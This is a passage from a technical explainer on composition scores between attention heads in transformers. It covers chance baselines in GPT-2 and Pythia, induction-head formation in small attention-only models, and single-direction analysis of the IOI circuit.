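The upper limit of 0.74 in the example comes from pairing the largest shares with each other and the second largest with each other: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. No orientation of the writer does better. The tighter denominator of Turner and Strand rests on the same fact. If σ_i and s_i are the two heads' gains, each listed from largest to smallest, their score is

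    ‖RW‖ / √(Σ_i σ_i² s_i²)

which equals C divided by the highest C that any rotation of the writer could give. The example's scores of 0.49 and 0.99 are therefore fractions of the best possible score, and after the swap the pair is almost as well aligned as its gains allow.

The sum under the root includes only matched pairs. *formalizing composition*, which reports the proposal, gives the correct denominator but misprints the step that justifies it. For two heads with the same directions in the same order, the post writes ‖RW‖² as a double sum over every pairing of a reader gain with a writer gain. The unmatched terms should vanish, because different directions of one head are perpendicular and their cosines are zero. In the example, the double sum would give (4 + 1) × (9 + 1) = 50, which is the square of the original denominator. The correct single sum is 4 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 37.

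The post began with three requirements for a score. Besides meeting the post's condition for a score of 1, the score should be 0 exactly when the reader ignores everything the writer adds, and it should rise smoothly in between. C and the Turner–Strand score both meet the requirement for 0. The post's first attempt was the share of the writer's output dimensions that the reader does not entirely ignore, which can only change in steps.

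Because the tighter denominator depends on the gains, the score no longer has one chance level for all pairs. The mean of the squared score is 1/d divided by the highest possible C². For two single-channel components in GPT-2 small, the chance level stays at 0.036. For two heads with 64 equal channels each, it is 0.29. A Turner–Strand score of 0.29 could therefore be due to chance for one pair and eight times the chance level for another. In the small example, the chance level is 0.58, so the first reader's 0.49 is still slightly below chance.

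The choice of denominator doesn't affect a z-score that compares a pair with chance. Both denominators depend only on the gains, which rotation doesn't change, so each denominator scales the observed C² and all the chance values by the same factor, and that factor cancels. Turner and Strand's score is still useful for measuring how well a pair matches compared with the best match possible for that pair.

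Turner and Strand also did preliminary work on GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available language models. The post cites this work as evidence that the heads' matrices have full rank, but reports no composition scores from it.

### Most trained pairs are far from chance

Wang computed z for every pair of an earlier and a later head in seven models. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance and the percentage at least two below. For unrelated heads, both would be about 2%.

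| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

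Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of pairs are outside the range that chance would explain, depending on the model. The distances are large. In GPT-2 small, the median z is +16 for K-composition pairs above that range and −8 for those below it. The numbers don't depend on an approximation to the chance distribution's mean or spread. When Wang rotated every pair in GPT-2 small 500 times and counted again, each percentage agreed to within a tenth of a point.

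For K- and Q-composition, above-chance pairs outnumber below-chance pairs in every model, though only barely for K in GPT-Neo-125M. Below-chance K pairs become rarer as models grow, falling from 34% to 23% across the GPT-2 sizes and from 27% to 4% across the Pythia sizes. Three sizes per family are too few to establish a general trend, so this pattern still needs checking in other models.

V-composition shows the opposite pattern in all seven models, with at least half of the pairs scoring below chance and at most a third above. Wang regards this as consistent with the 2021 result that V-composition was insignificant in a small two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues had also tested that result by running the model without the virtual-head terms, which changed its predictions little. But finding that V-composition is rare is different from finding that it scores below chance. Nearly 2,400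 head pairs in GPT-2 small have V scores above chance, and their median z of +15 is about the same as for K. GPT-2 small therefore has some strong V pairs, although in most pairs the directions overlap less than random directions would.

Nobody has explained that majority. Wang describes it as active suppression and leaves the reason open. "Suppression" may suggest too much, since a pair can score low for reasons that aren't specific to that pair. If most heads took their values from one part of the stream and wrote to another, nearly every V score would be low, even if training hadn't pushed any particular heads apart. The percentages alone can't distinguish this explanation from one in which it had.

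The balance between above-chance and below-chance pairs also depends on the layers involved. For each combination of layers in GPT-2 small, Wang pooled the three kinds of composition and subtracted the percentage of pairs below chance from the percentage above. Above-chance pairs are more common where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to heads one to three layers later, and below-chance pairs are more common among heads in layers 7 to 11. Heads in layer 0 score mostly below chance when writing to heads in layers 1 to 7, but mostly above chance when writing to heads in layers 10 and 11.

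### Above-chance pairs come first in training

A model with random initial weights should score at chance, because training has not yet aligned its heads. Wang confirmed this for an untrained model with the same shape as GPT-2 small and for Pythia-160m before its first training step. In both, 2–3% of pairs were beyond two standard deviations on each side. This result mainly checks the formulas, but it also shows that the percentages in trained models result from training.

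Pythia's public release includes copies of the models from many points in training, which let Wang follow the change. Each cell again gives the percentages above and below chance.

| Model and training step | K | Q | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
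| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 143,000 (final) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training, most K and Q pairs already score above chance and almost none score below, though chance alone would put about 2% below. All the scores seem to have risen together, which would happen if many heads began to read and write along the same few directions. It seems less likely that thousands of separate links formed at once, but Wang doesn't test one explanation against the other.

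Below-chance pairs mostly appear between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and become more common after that. In Pythia-160m, though, 7% of V-composition pairs are already below chance by step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B, 56% of V-composition pairs are above chance at step 1,000 and none are below, but by the end of training half are below. The architecture alone therefore doesn't force V scores to be low. Something later in training lowers them, and in the larger model it also lowers many K and Q scores that had been above chance.

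The public files labelled as steps 0 and 16,000 of Pythia-2.8B contain the final weights, so Wang had to leave them out. The starting point for that model is therefore inferred from the smaller models.

### What a large z-score does not show

In GPT-2 small, about 13,400 of the 28,512 possible links between heads (47%, averaged across the three kinds of composition) score at least two standard deviations above chance. The IOI circuit has a few dozen known links. Scores this far above chance are too common to mark a link as important.

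A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the chance level gives no reason to prefer one cutoff to another, because almost any threshold would divide pairs that all differ from chance beyond doubt. Chance alone would put about 650 links above z = 2 and practically none above z = 6, while half of the above-chance K pairs are at +16 or more.

A small effect can also produce a large z-score. For L4H7 and L8H10, zero overlap corresponds to z = −36, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance value of C². The trained pair's z of 15.7 therefore means that C² is about 1.44 times its chance value, and C is 0.043 instead of 0.036. That z is about 3% of the ceiling of 543. It is still large because chance scores vary very little for heads with many channels.

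A negative z doesn't rule out a link either. Suppose two heads have 64 equal channels each, share one direction, and are otherwise perpendicular. The reader receives everything the writer puts along that direction, which may be all the task needs. Yet C² is 1/4,096, less than a fifth of the chance value, and z is −40. Wang calls pairs with a z of −2 or less "avoidant", which would be misleading here.

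Random orientation may also not be the right comparison, because it treats all 768 directions of the stream alike, while trained models use some more than others. Wang found, for instance, that the heads of every layer read the directions of the token vectors more than chance would predict. A head that writes along these directions will score above chance with many readers, even if it has no special connection to any of them. Wang expects trained weights to be far from the random baseline for this kind of reason, and he does not use that baseline to decide which links between heads stand out.

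The same baseline works much better for neurons. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, and if their directions were random, about 14 of these pairs would have a C of 0.2 or more. Wang counted 140,927, which is ten thousand times the expected number but only 0.02% of all pairs. Most of the rest follow the chance distribution closely, so comparing neuron pairs with chance picks out a small group. Most head pairs differ from chance, so a head pair can only stand out by comparison with other trained pairs. Wang uses that comparison to pick out links between heads.

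## Does the score find induction heads in small models?

In GPT-2 small, so many pairs of heads score above chance that a high score is weak evidence that a link is important. The score first succeeded in a far smaller model, with few enough pairs of heads to view all at once. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Their models typically have 12 heads per layer and a stream of width 768, the same as GPT-2 small. Only layer-0 heads can be writers and only layer-1 heads can be readers, so there are 144 pairs and, with three scores per pair, 432 scores.

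### One writer, several induction heads

In the model Elhage and colleagues analysed most closely, only K-composition stood out, and all of it came from one layer-0 head. This head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Several layer-1 heads use its output to compute their keys. Elhage and colleagues often saw this pattern in small two-layer models, though not always.

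The scores singled out the layer-1 heads before the authors looked at what those heads do on text. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the heads often attend to an earlier copy of the token that comes next, for example when the name "Dursley", which the model sees in pieces, occurs again. If the current token hasn't occurred before, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. A single well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so the authors also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words tend to follow others doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, so they are induction heads.

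The search was easier in this model than it would be in GPT-2 because this model adds position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K. The residual stream never contains them, so no head can copy a position from one token to another. That rules out the second induction mechanism, in which an earlier head supplies a position to the induction head's queries. The obvious remaining way to build an induction head was K-composition with a head that looks back one token.

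### Matching and copying

Induction requires more than a high C_K. In the "red fox" example, the key at "fox" has to match a query from another "red" better than a query from "blue". The head must then make "fox", rather than some other word, more likely.

Elhage and colleagues tested both conditions by extending the weight products to tokens. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into its stream vector, and W_U the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for each possible next token. The two products are

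    matching:  W_Eᵀ W_QKʳ W_OVʷ W_E
    copying:   W_U W_OVʳ W_E

The matching and copying matrices each have one row and one column per token. A diagonal entry of the matching matrix shows how much a token attends to positions right after a copy of itself. A diagonal entry of the copying matrix shows how much attending to a token raises that token's own score. An ideal induction head would have large positive numbers on both diagonals.

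With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the authors summarised it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means the matrix sends some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. The authors plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two matrices were, and all induction heads were in the extreme corner where both sets of eigenvalues are positive.

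Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 3 here, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens copy themselves on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

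They also raise the worry that the check is circular, because they had picked these heads for their high K-composition and one of the two matrices they then tested is the K-composition product itself. They reply that a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. This is right, because the norm ignores signs. Multiplying the writer's W_OV by −1 leaves C_K unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of the matching matrix. High K-composition also gives no reason to expect the reader's own W_OV to copy, yet it did in every induction head.

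That reply assumes the authors selected the heads by C_K, but because of the software error described earlier, they used a different number.

### What the error did to the result

The authors' library moved W_Qᵀ from the front of the chain W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V to the end, which can change the norm. An example with a stream of width 2 shows which heads this favours. Suppose e1 holds the token at a position, e2 holds the token before it, and all gains are 1. A previous-token head reads e1 and writes e2. Two readers take their keys from e2. One is an induction head, which forms its query from e1 and so attends to positions where the preceding token equals the current token. The other forms its query from e2, so it attends to positions where the preceding token equals the token before the current one.

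For both readers, W_K W_O W_V is the row (1, 0). The column W_Qᵀ is (1, 0) for the induction head and (0, 1) for the other head.

| Reader | W_QK W_OV, by rows | Norm | Trace | Reordered product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other head | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both readers take in everything the writer adds, so both should get a C_K of 1. The reordered product is a single number here because each head has only one channel. That number equals the trace in both rows, so the reordering shortcut is safe for traces. It equals the norm only for the induction head, and using the shortcut for norms misses the other reader's K-composition entirely.

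The diagram therefore favoured induction heads more than a diagram of composition scores should. This weakens the reply to the circularity worry, because the faulty number is high only if the reader's queries use the directions that the previous-token head read from, which is part of what the matching matrix tests. The signs are still independent evidence, because multiplying a writer by −1 would not change the faulty number. The copying result is also independent evidence, because the reader's W_OV doesn't enter either version of the K-composition formula.

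K-composition with the previous-token head is still the main link after the correction, and it is as important as before. The main addition is the layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens, which could help an induction head match more than one token. Suppose the text contains "the red fox" and later "the red". At the second "red", a previous-token head can supply "the" to the query, and at "fox", a head that looks two tokens back can supply "the" to the key. The induction head can then prefer a "fox" that followed "the red" to one that followed "a red". Elhage and colleagues had already described this design as a likely explanation for similar heads in other two-layer models. The design uses the term of the attention score in which one writer contributes through the query and another through the key.

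The authors had also concluded from the faulty diagram that most heads in the model take no part in substantial composition and work separately, each linking one earlier token to the next. They later wrote that the model contains more composition than it had seemed to.

### Testing V-composition without the score

The error affected V-composition scores too, so the original diagram is poor evidence that V-composition is negligible in this model. The authors had a second reason to check that claim. Even if no single virtual head matters, 144 of them might matter together. Virtual heads exist only as terms in an expanded equation, so there is no output to set to zero. The authors removed them by running the model several times:

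1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The model then predicts from the current token alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 to the stream. Every head now contributes, but the layer-1 heads' contributions contain nothing from layer 0. Save the new outputs that the heads compute.
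4. Run it once more with the outputs saved in step 3. The layer-1 heads now pass on what they took from layer 0, which restores the virtual heads.

The model's prediction error fell only slightly between steps 3 and 4, and this fall is the combined contribution of all the virtual heads. The individual heads contributed more, especially those in layer 1.

This test doesn't use the composition score, so the software error doesn't affect it. It also doesn't measure Q- or K-composition, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. The authors expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

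*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, cites ablation experiments as evidence that induction heads in attention-only models support in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Ablating a reader shows that it matters but not which writer it depends on, and the composition score is meant to measure that dependence.

### When the link forms during training

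*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracks K-composition scores throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model, rather than only at the end. The model has about 3.4 million parameters, a residual stream of width 256, and 8 heads per layer, each of width 32. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps.

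The researchers divided training into five stages, LM1 to LM5, using a measure of how many ways the weights can change slightly without changing the model's error. The boundaries are where this measure levels off. In LM1, up to step 900, the model learns which token tends to follow the current one. In LM2, up to step 6,500, it learns common short sequences and begins to use position. Previous-token heads form in LM3, up to step 8,500, and induction heads form in LM4, up to step 17,000. They found no significant change in LM5.

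The final induction circuit consists of two previous-token heads, L0H1 and L0H4, and two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7. These heads begin to compose in LM2, well before the induction heads start to attend to the right tokens in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit begins to form in the weights before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. This is a little too strong, because they also report that some layer-0 heads begin to attend more to the previous token during LM2, so the order is clearer for the induction heads.

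A rise early in training wouldn't be enough to identify the circuit, because most K scores in the Pythia models are already above chance after 1,000 steps, regardless of what the heads later do. In the small model, the induction heads' scores with the previous-token heads stand out more clearly in later stages, as the induction heads' scores with other layer-0 heads drop.

Hoogland and colleagues use composition scores to identify the two layer-0 heads that belong to the circuit, so the scores can't also serve as an independent test of that choice. Attention patterns provide a separate test, and they support the same choice. On random sequences, these two heads increasingly attend to the previous token during stages LM3 and LM4, as the circuit requires.

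### Links between other heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied the same training run and classified most of the heads not involved in induction as multigram heads. These help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from". Five are in layer 0 and six are in layer 1. The one remaining head, L0H5, attends almost entirely to the current token.

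| Writer | Reader | K-composition during training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: L0H1, L0H4 | Induction: L1H6, L1H7 | begins to develop in LM2 |
| Multigram (layer 0) | Multigram (layer 1) | falls in LM2, rises from LM4 |
| Multigram (layer 0) | Induction: L1H6, L1H7 | begins to fall in LM4 |
| Current-token: L0H5 | Multigram (layer 1) | rises steeply late in LM4, falls as steeply early in LM5 |

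A shift in the chance level can't explain these changes, because at this width it stays at about 0.06 throughout training.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues interpret the second row as a change of role. They argue that multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences separately until about the end of LM3. The layer-0 heads then drop some of these sequences and begin to support the layer-1 heads, which take on more complex ones. For example, L0H0 helps predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago" at step 8,500, but L1H0 has taken over by the end of training.

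They used path patching to test one such link, from the layer-0 multigram heads to L1H5, which specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. They replaced the multigram heads' outputs with their averages, but only in the input to L1H5. On sentences with nested brackets, this increased the model's error starting at about the time they expected the heads to change roles. On sentences without nesting, it increased the error during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

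This is better evidence than agreement between two scores, because the intervention changes the reading head's input. It doesn't test K-composition specifically, since the replacement affected L1H5's queries, keys and values together and the effect could have come through any of them. A weight score also can't capture the difference between nested and unnested brackets. The link matters much more for one than for the other, but the weights, and so the score, are the same for both.

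The scores from one layer-0 multigram head to the six multigram heads in layer 1 also rise and fall together. The researchers take this as a sign of a coordinated circuit. It could also mean the layer-1 heads read many of the same directions, so that a single change in what the layer-0 head writes raises all six scores. Path patching into L1H5 alone can't show whether all six links are useful or only one is and the other five are by-products.

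L0H5 is harder to explain. Ablating it harms the model most during LM4. Its scores with the layer-1 multigram heads climb steeply towards the end of that stage and then drop again, so scoring only the finished model would miss the rise. The head clearly has a temporary role, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues don't yet fully understand it.

These timings come from one training run. The researchers trained three more models in the same way. Two of the four models have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two have one of each. The researchers compared the types of head and how they develop across runs, but not the composition scores.

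### Intervening in training

A rising score shows that two heads are becoming aligned, but not that the alignment causes the induction head to form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping, or holding chosen activations in place throughout training. They identified three subcircuits that interact to drive the formation of induction heads and the accompanying abrupt improvement in prediction.

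No single composition score could track a process with several interacting parts. For example, C_K can be high while the queries still match the wrong tokens or W_OV doesn't yet copy.

### Small models are an easy case

The two-layer models show that an important link can produce a high score, and that researchers starting from the scores can find a mechanism nobody had described before. They are much weaker evidence that a high score in another model indicates an important link, because several features of small models make the search easier.

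One is that heads in the two-layer models have more room in the stream. In both models, the widths of the layer-0 heads add up to exactly the width of the stream (12 × 64 = 768 in the 2021 design and 8 × 32 = 256 in the later one). These heads could in principle all write in perpendicular directions, although they would still share the stream with the token vectors. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads write to the stream before the last layer, which is far too many for them all to use perpendicular directions, so a head reading from the stream can hardly avoid taking in output from heads that are irrelevant to its task.

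In the small models, layer-1 heads receive the output of layer-0 heads directly, and layer-0 heads read only token vectors, apart from the position vectors used in their queries and keys. In GPT-2 small, ten layers of heads and eleven MLPs sit between a head in layer 0 and a head in layer 11. The product of the two heads' matrices leaves out whatever those components do with the first head's output.

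Both small models also leave position vectors out of the residual stream. In GPT-2, induction heads can work through Q-composition instead of K-composition, so they don't all need a high C_K.

Elhage and colleagues nonetheless expected part of the result to carry over to large models. They reported that large models form many induction heads, and that these still rely on K-composition with a previous-token head. They were more cautious about understanding the rest of a large model this way, because MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and many attention heads interact with the MLPs.

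## Why does the score miss known links in GPT-2, and does splitting heads into single directions help?

Researchers can check a score computed from weights against the few dozen known links of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this in *Talking Heads* and found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. Their evidence is limited to a set of plots around one S-inhibition head, L7H9, without ranks or error rates.

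They suspected that heads communicate through only one or two directions, which a score for whole heads mixes with dozens of unrelated ones.

### How one shared direction gets lost

Suppose a writer and a reader in GPT-2 small have 64 equal gains each. One output direction of the writer coincides with one input direction of the reader, and the rest match only as well as chance. C² is then the plain average of 4,096 squared cosines, which add up as follows:

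- The shared direction contributes 1.
- The shared direction is perpendicular to the other 63 directions of each head, so 126 of the cosines are 0.
- The remaining 63 × 63 = 3,969 cosines involve directions in the other 767 dimensions. Their squares average 1/767, which adds 5.17.

The total is 6.17, so C² = 6.17/4,096 = 0.00151 and C = 0.039. For unrelated heads the total would be 5.33 and C would be 0.036. A perfect match along one direction therefore raises C by less than 8%.

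This pair's z-score of 7.8 is well above chance, but it would fall in the lower half of GPT-2 small's above-chance pairs, where Wang found median z-scores of 16 for K-composition, 18 for Q-composition and 15 for V-composition.

Dilution hides a link when the shared direction's shares of the squared gain in the two heads have a small product. If that direction had a tenth of the squared gain in each head, its term alone would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, nearly eight times the chance level of C², and the link would be easy to detect with the whole-head score.

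### Scoring one direction at a time

Merullo and colleagues' remedy is to split the writer into its channels and score each one separately:

1. Split the writer's W_OV into its 64 channels, s_ℓ a_ℓ b_ℓᵀ, where a_ℓ is the channel's output direction.
2. Compute the composition score between each channel and the reader's whole matrix R. The gain s_ℓ cancels and b_ℓ has length one, so the score is C_ℓ = ‖R a_ℓ‖ / ‖R‖.
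3. Look for one or two scores far above the rest.
4. Run the model with those channels removed or altered, to see whether the reader depends on them.

In the example above, the shared channel's C² is 1/64, which is twelve times chance. Its C is 0.125, while the other 63 channels score about 0.036, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The z-score rises from 7.8 to 65.

The channel scores contain nothing that the whole-head score leaves out. The formula for C² rearranges into

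    C² = Σ_ℓ q_ℓ C_ℓ²

where q_ℓ is again the channel's share of the writer's squared gain. In the earlier example with d = 4, the writer's two channels have squared scores of 0.2 and 0 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the same 0.18 as before. Splitting only shows the numbers that the whole-head score averages.

Splitting heads into single directions also has drawbacks. GPT-2 small now has about 1.8 million scores (28,512 × 64) instead of 28,512. Taking the highest of 64 scores also inflates the result, because the largest of 64 chance scores is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. Because the writer's gain cancels in step 2, a channel that adds almost nothing to the stream can score as high as the writer's main one.

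### Single directions in the IOI circuit

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to the S-inhibition heads and one name-mover head, L9H9, which they say is representative. We write L8H6.2 for channel 2 of L8H6. Channels are numbered from zero in decreasing order of gain, so L8H6.2 has the third-largest gain.

L8H6.2's link to L9H9 scores five standard deviations above the mean for L8H6's 64 channels. This is large, since the maximum possible among 64 numbers is about 7.9, but it isn't comparable with Wang's z-scores because it is measured only against L8H6's own channels. The other three S-inhibition heads also have one dominant channel each.

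To test these channels, the researchers set one gain at a time to zero, split the edited W_OV back into an output matrix and a value matrix, and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. If the correct name is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John", the score is 1 when all attention is on "Mary", −1 when it is all on the first "John", and 0 when both get equal attention.

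Removing the channel with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%. The head's other channels act as controls, and in most heads only one or two of the 64 had a large effect. This is good evidence for the method, because the channel identified from the weights also affected the model's behaviour. The exception is L7H3, which also has an outlier channel in its weights, but removing that channel alone had little effect.

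In a more drastic edit, the researchers kept only the top-scoring channel in each S-inhibition head and removed the rest. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept the channel with the largest gain in each head, it fell to 0.04. The four channels chosen by composition score therefore preserve close to half of the effect, and choosing by gain would have missed them. The rest of the effect depends on channels that the method doesn't single out.

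The researchers also tested what the direction encodes. They replaced a head's output with a multiple of one channel's output direction, so the output no longer depended on what the head attended to. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Scaling L8H10.1 down made L9H9 avoid whichever name came first, and scaling it up made L9H9 avoid whichever came second. The direction thus encodes a position in the sentence, not a name or which name is correct. Neither random heads nor channels with other functions had this effect.

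The duplicate-token head L3H0 has two outlying channels, L3H0.1 and L3H0.2, in its link to L7H9.6. On long sequences of random tokens, these directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Adding a vector in the plane they span to the residual stream at "Mary" or at the first "John", just before the S-inhibition heads, changed which name L9H9 avoided. In the IOI circuit, L3H0's signal is at the second "John", so this experiment shows that later heads respond to the plane but doesn't reproduce the original link.

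### Could the intervention be misleading?

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that changing activations along a chosen direction can mislead. The direction may combine two components. One carries the information, but later heads ignore it. The other normally stays constant, but changing it affects the output. The intervention then works even though the model doesn't use that direction.

Merullo and colleagues replied by swapping the values along the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences. The swap removed an average of 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. They compare this with results from Makelov and colleagues, where the same two measures were −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task.

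These figures show that the inhibition directions have a strong effect, but an illusory direction could have one too. How the researchers chose the directions is better evidence that they are not illusory. Each is an output direction of a head in the IOI circuit, and the researchers picked it by its match with the reader's weights rather than by searching for whatever changed the answer. Zeroing a gain also avoids much of the problem, because it only removes something the head was writing.

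### From two names to a list

If the inhibition directions encode position, they might matter for longer lists too. Merullo and colleagues built a task in which the model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and must name the missing one. They tested lists of 3 to 20 objects, with 250 prompts per length. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to answer with the last object.

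Scaling one channel could move L9H9's attention only to the first or the last object. The researchers also tried every combination of 21 values for each of three S-inhibition channels. Different regions of this three-dimensional space directed L9H9's attention to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which the researchers connect to the model's poor accuracy on long lists.

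Moving the three channels into the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows how much control the directions have over L9H9, not that the model could find the region by itself.

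### Why K-composition shows no outlier

The method failed for K-composition. When Merullo and colleagues split the previous-token head L4H11 and scored its channels against the induction head L5H5, no channel stood out. They therefore left K-composition out of their main experiments.

Two heads can be linked even if no channel is an outlier. If they share the same 64 directions with equal gains, every channel gets the same score, so none stands out, although the whole-head z-score is as high as it can be. Looking for outliers can find a link only if most of the writer's channels are not part of it.

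The two kinds of link also carry different amounts of information. An S-inhibition head only needs to pass on whether the name is the first or the second, and one direction is enough for that. A previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. Merullo and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the whole-head scores fit it. In Wang's scores for GPT-2 small, L4H11 is the top-ranked K-composition writer into all five induction heads that he identified from behaviour.

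The whole-head score therefore detects a link that splitting misses, so Merullo and colleagues' complaint about noise does not hold for all known links. Channel scores suit links that use one or two directions, but whole-head scores are the better fit when a link uses many. Someone who doesn't yet know the circuit can't tell which kind of link to expect.

### The circuit was already known

All the successes above began with a pair of heads that earlier work had found by running the model. Merullo and colleagues list this reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation. It matters less for choosing a channel, because the score picked one of 64 without using the model's behaviour, and the edit confirmed the pick in three of four heads. There is much weaker evidence that the score can identify which heads to look at.

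The researchers report finding most of the IOI circuit from weights alone. They started from L7H9.6, which they already knew to be an inhibition channel, and scored it against earlier and later heads. Heads in the circuit stood out more clearly than they did in the whole-head scores, but the researchers judged this by eye, from plots with the known heads circled. They give no threshold and don't say how many heads outside the circuit, if any, scored as high.

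*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives a more informative report by ranking the earlier heads that feed each head in the IOI circuit, over 100 cases. An S-inhibition head appeared among those feeding a name-mover head every time, at a median rank of 4. When the ranking included layer 0, duplicate-token heads rose to ranks 1 and 2, but they also did so on sentences without a repeated name, so the paper doesn't count this as further evidence of a link specific to the task. A score computed from weights alone can't be checked this way because it is the same for every sentence.

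Pythia-160m also has an S-inhibition head, L6H6, whose effect on a name-mover head, L9H5, comes mainly from a single channel. This suggests that narrow links are not limited to GPT-2, but the same objection applies because Merullo and colleagues again used path patching to find the two heads first.

The closest they came to a blind test was a search for heads not already known to write into L9H9's queries. Four heads outside the IOI circuit (L6H1, L6H2, L6H7 and L8H3) had high-scoring channels. L8H3.0 had the strongest link to L9H9 of any head, including the S-inhibition heads, but removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

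L8H3 may serve another purpose. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on "book", but only about 5% if the verb doesn't suit the noun, such as "eating". The researchers proposed that it directs L9H9 towards plausible continuations. To test this, they added a large multiple of L8H3.0's output direction to the stream. L9H9's attention to the token that L8H3 attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the results were inconsistent across examples. This is only weak causal support for the link, which had the highest score of all and was the only new one they followed up. The researchers call for further study and don't claim to have found a circuit.

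### Later work on singular directions

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, point out that Merullo and colleagues chose one or two directions by hand in each case. They also find that the relevant directions depend on the input, which a fixed score can't reflect. Their own method splits the reader's W_QK and chooses its channels by a rule:

1. Run the model on a prompt and split a head's attention score for two positions into one term per channel.
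2. Treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less.
3. Keep the remaining channels as the signal, and measure how much each earlier head wrote along their directions.

If the terms are 5, 3, 1, −2 and −3, the last four sum to −1 and count as noise, so the rule keeps only the channel whose term is 5. In GPT-2 small, the rule usually keeps 20 channels or fewer, and often only two or three.

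Franco and Crovella used this rule to trace links across all layers on 256 IOI prompts, and the heads they found generally included those already known to work with the reader. The rule needs neither a choice by hand nor a list of known heads. But it requires a prompt, so it doesn't show that anyone can find a circuit from the weights alone.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, chose channels by training rather than by hand. They gave each channel of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while turning off as many channels as possible. For IOI, about 9% of the channels were enough to reproduce the full model's answer 77% of the time. These channels did better than both the channels with the largest gains and randomly chosen ones.

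The training didn't use a list of IOI heads, yet the multipliers were high in the known heads and near zero in components outside known circuits. This independently supports the idea that a task uses few of a head's directions. The results vary by task. When the model had to continue a text with a larger number, under 5% of the channels remained, but with only those channels its answers matched the full model's just 33% of the time.

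Ahmad and colleagues' work doesn't answer the objection about prior knowledge, because the multipliers come from examples of a task they chose. They also explicitly study the inside of each head instead of communication between heads, and they acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful units.

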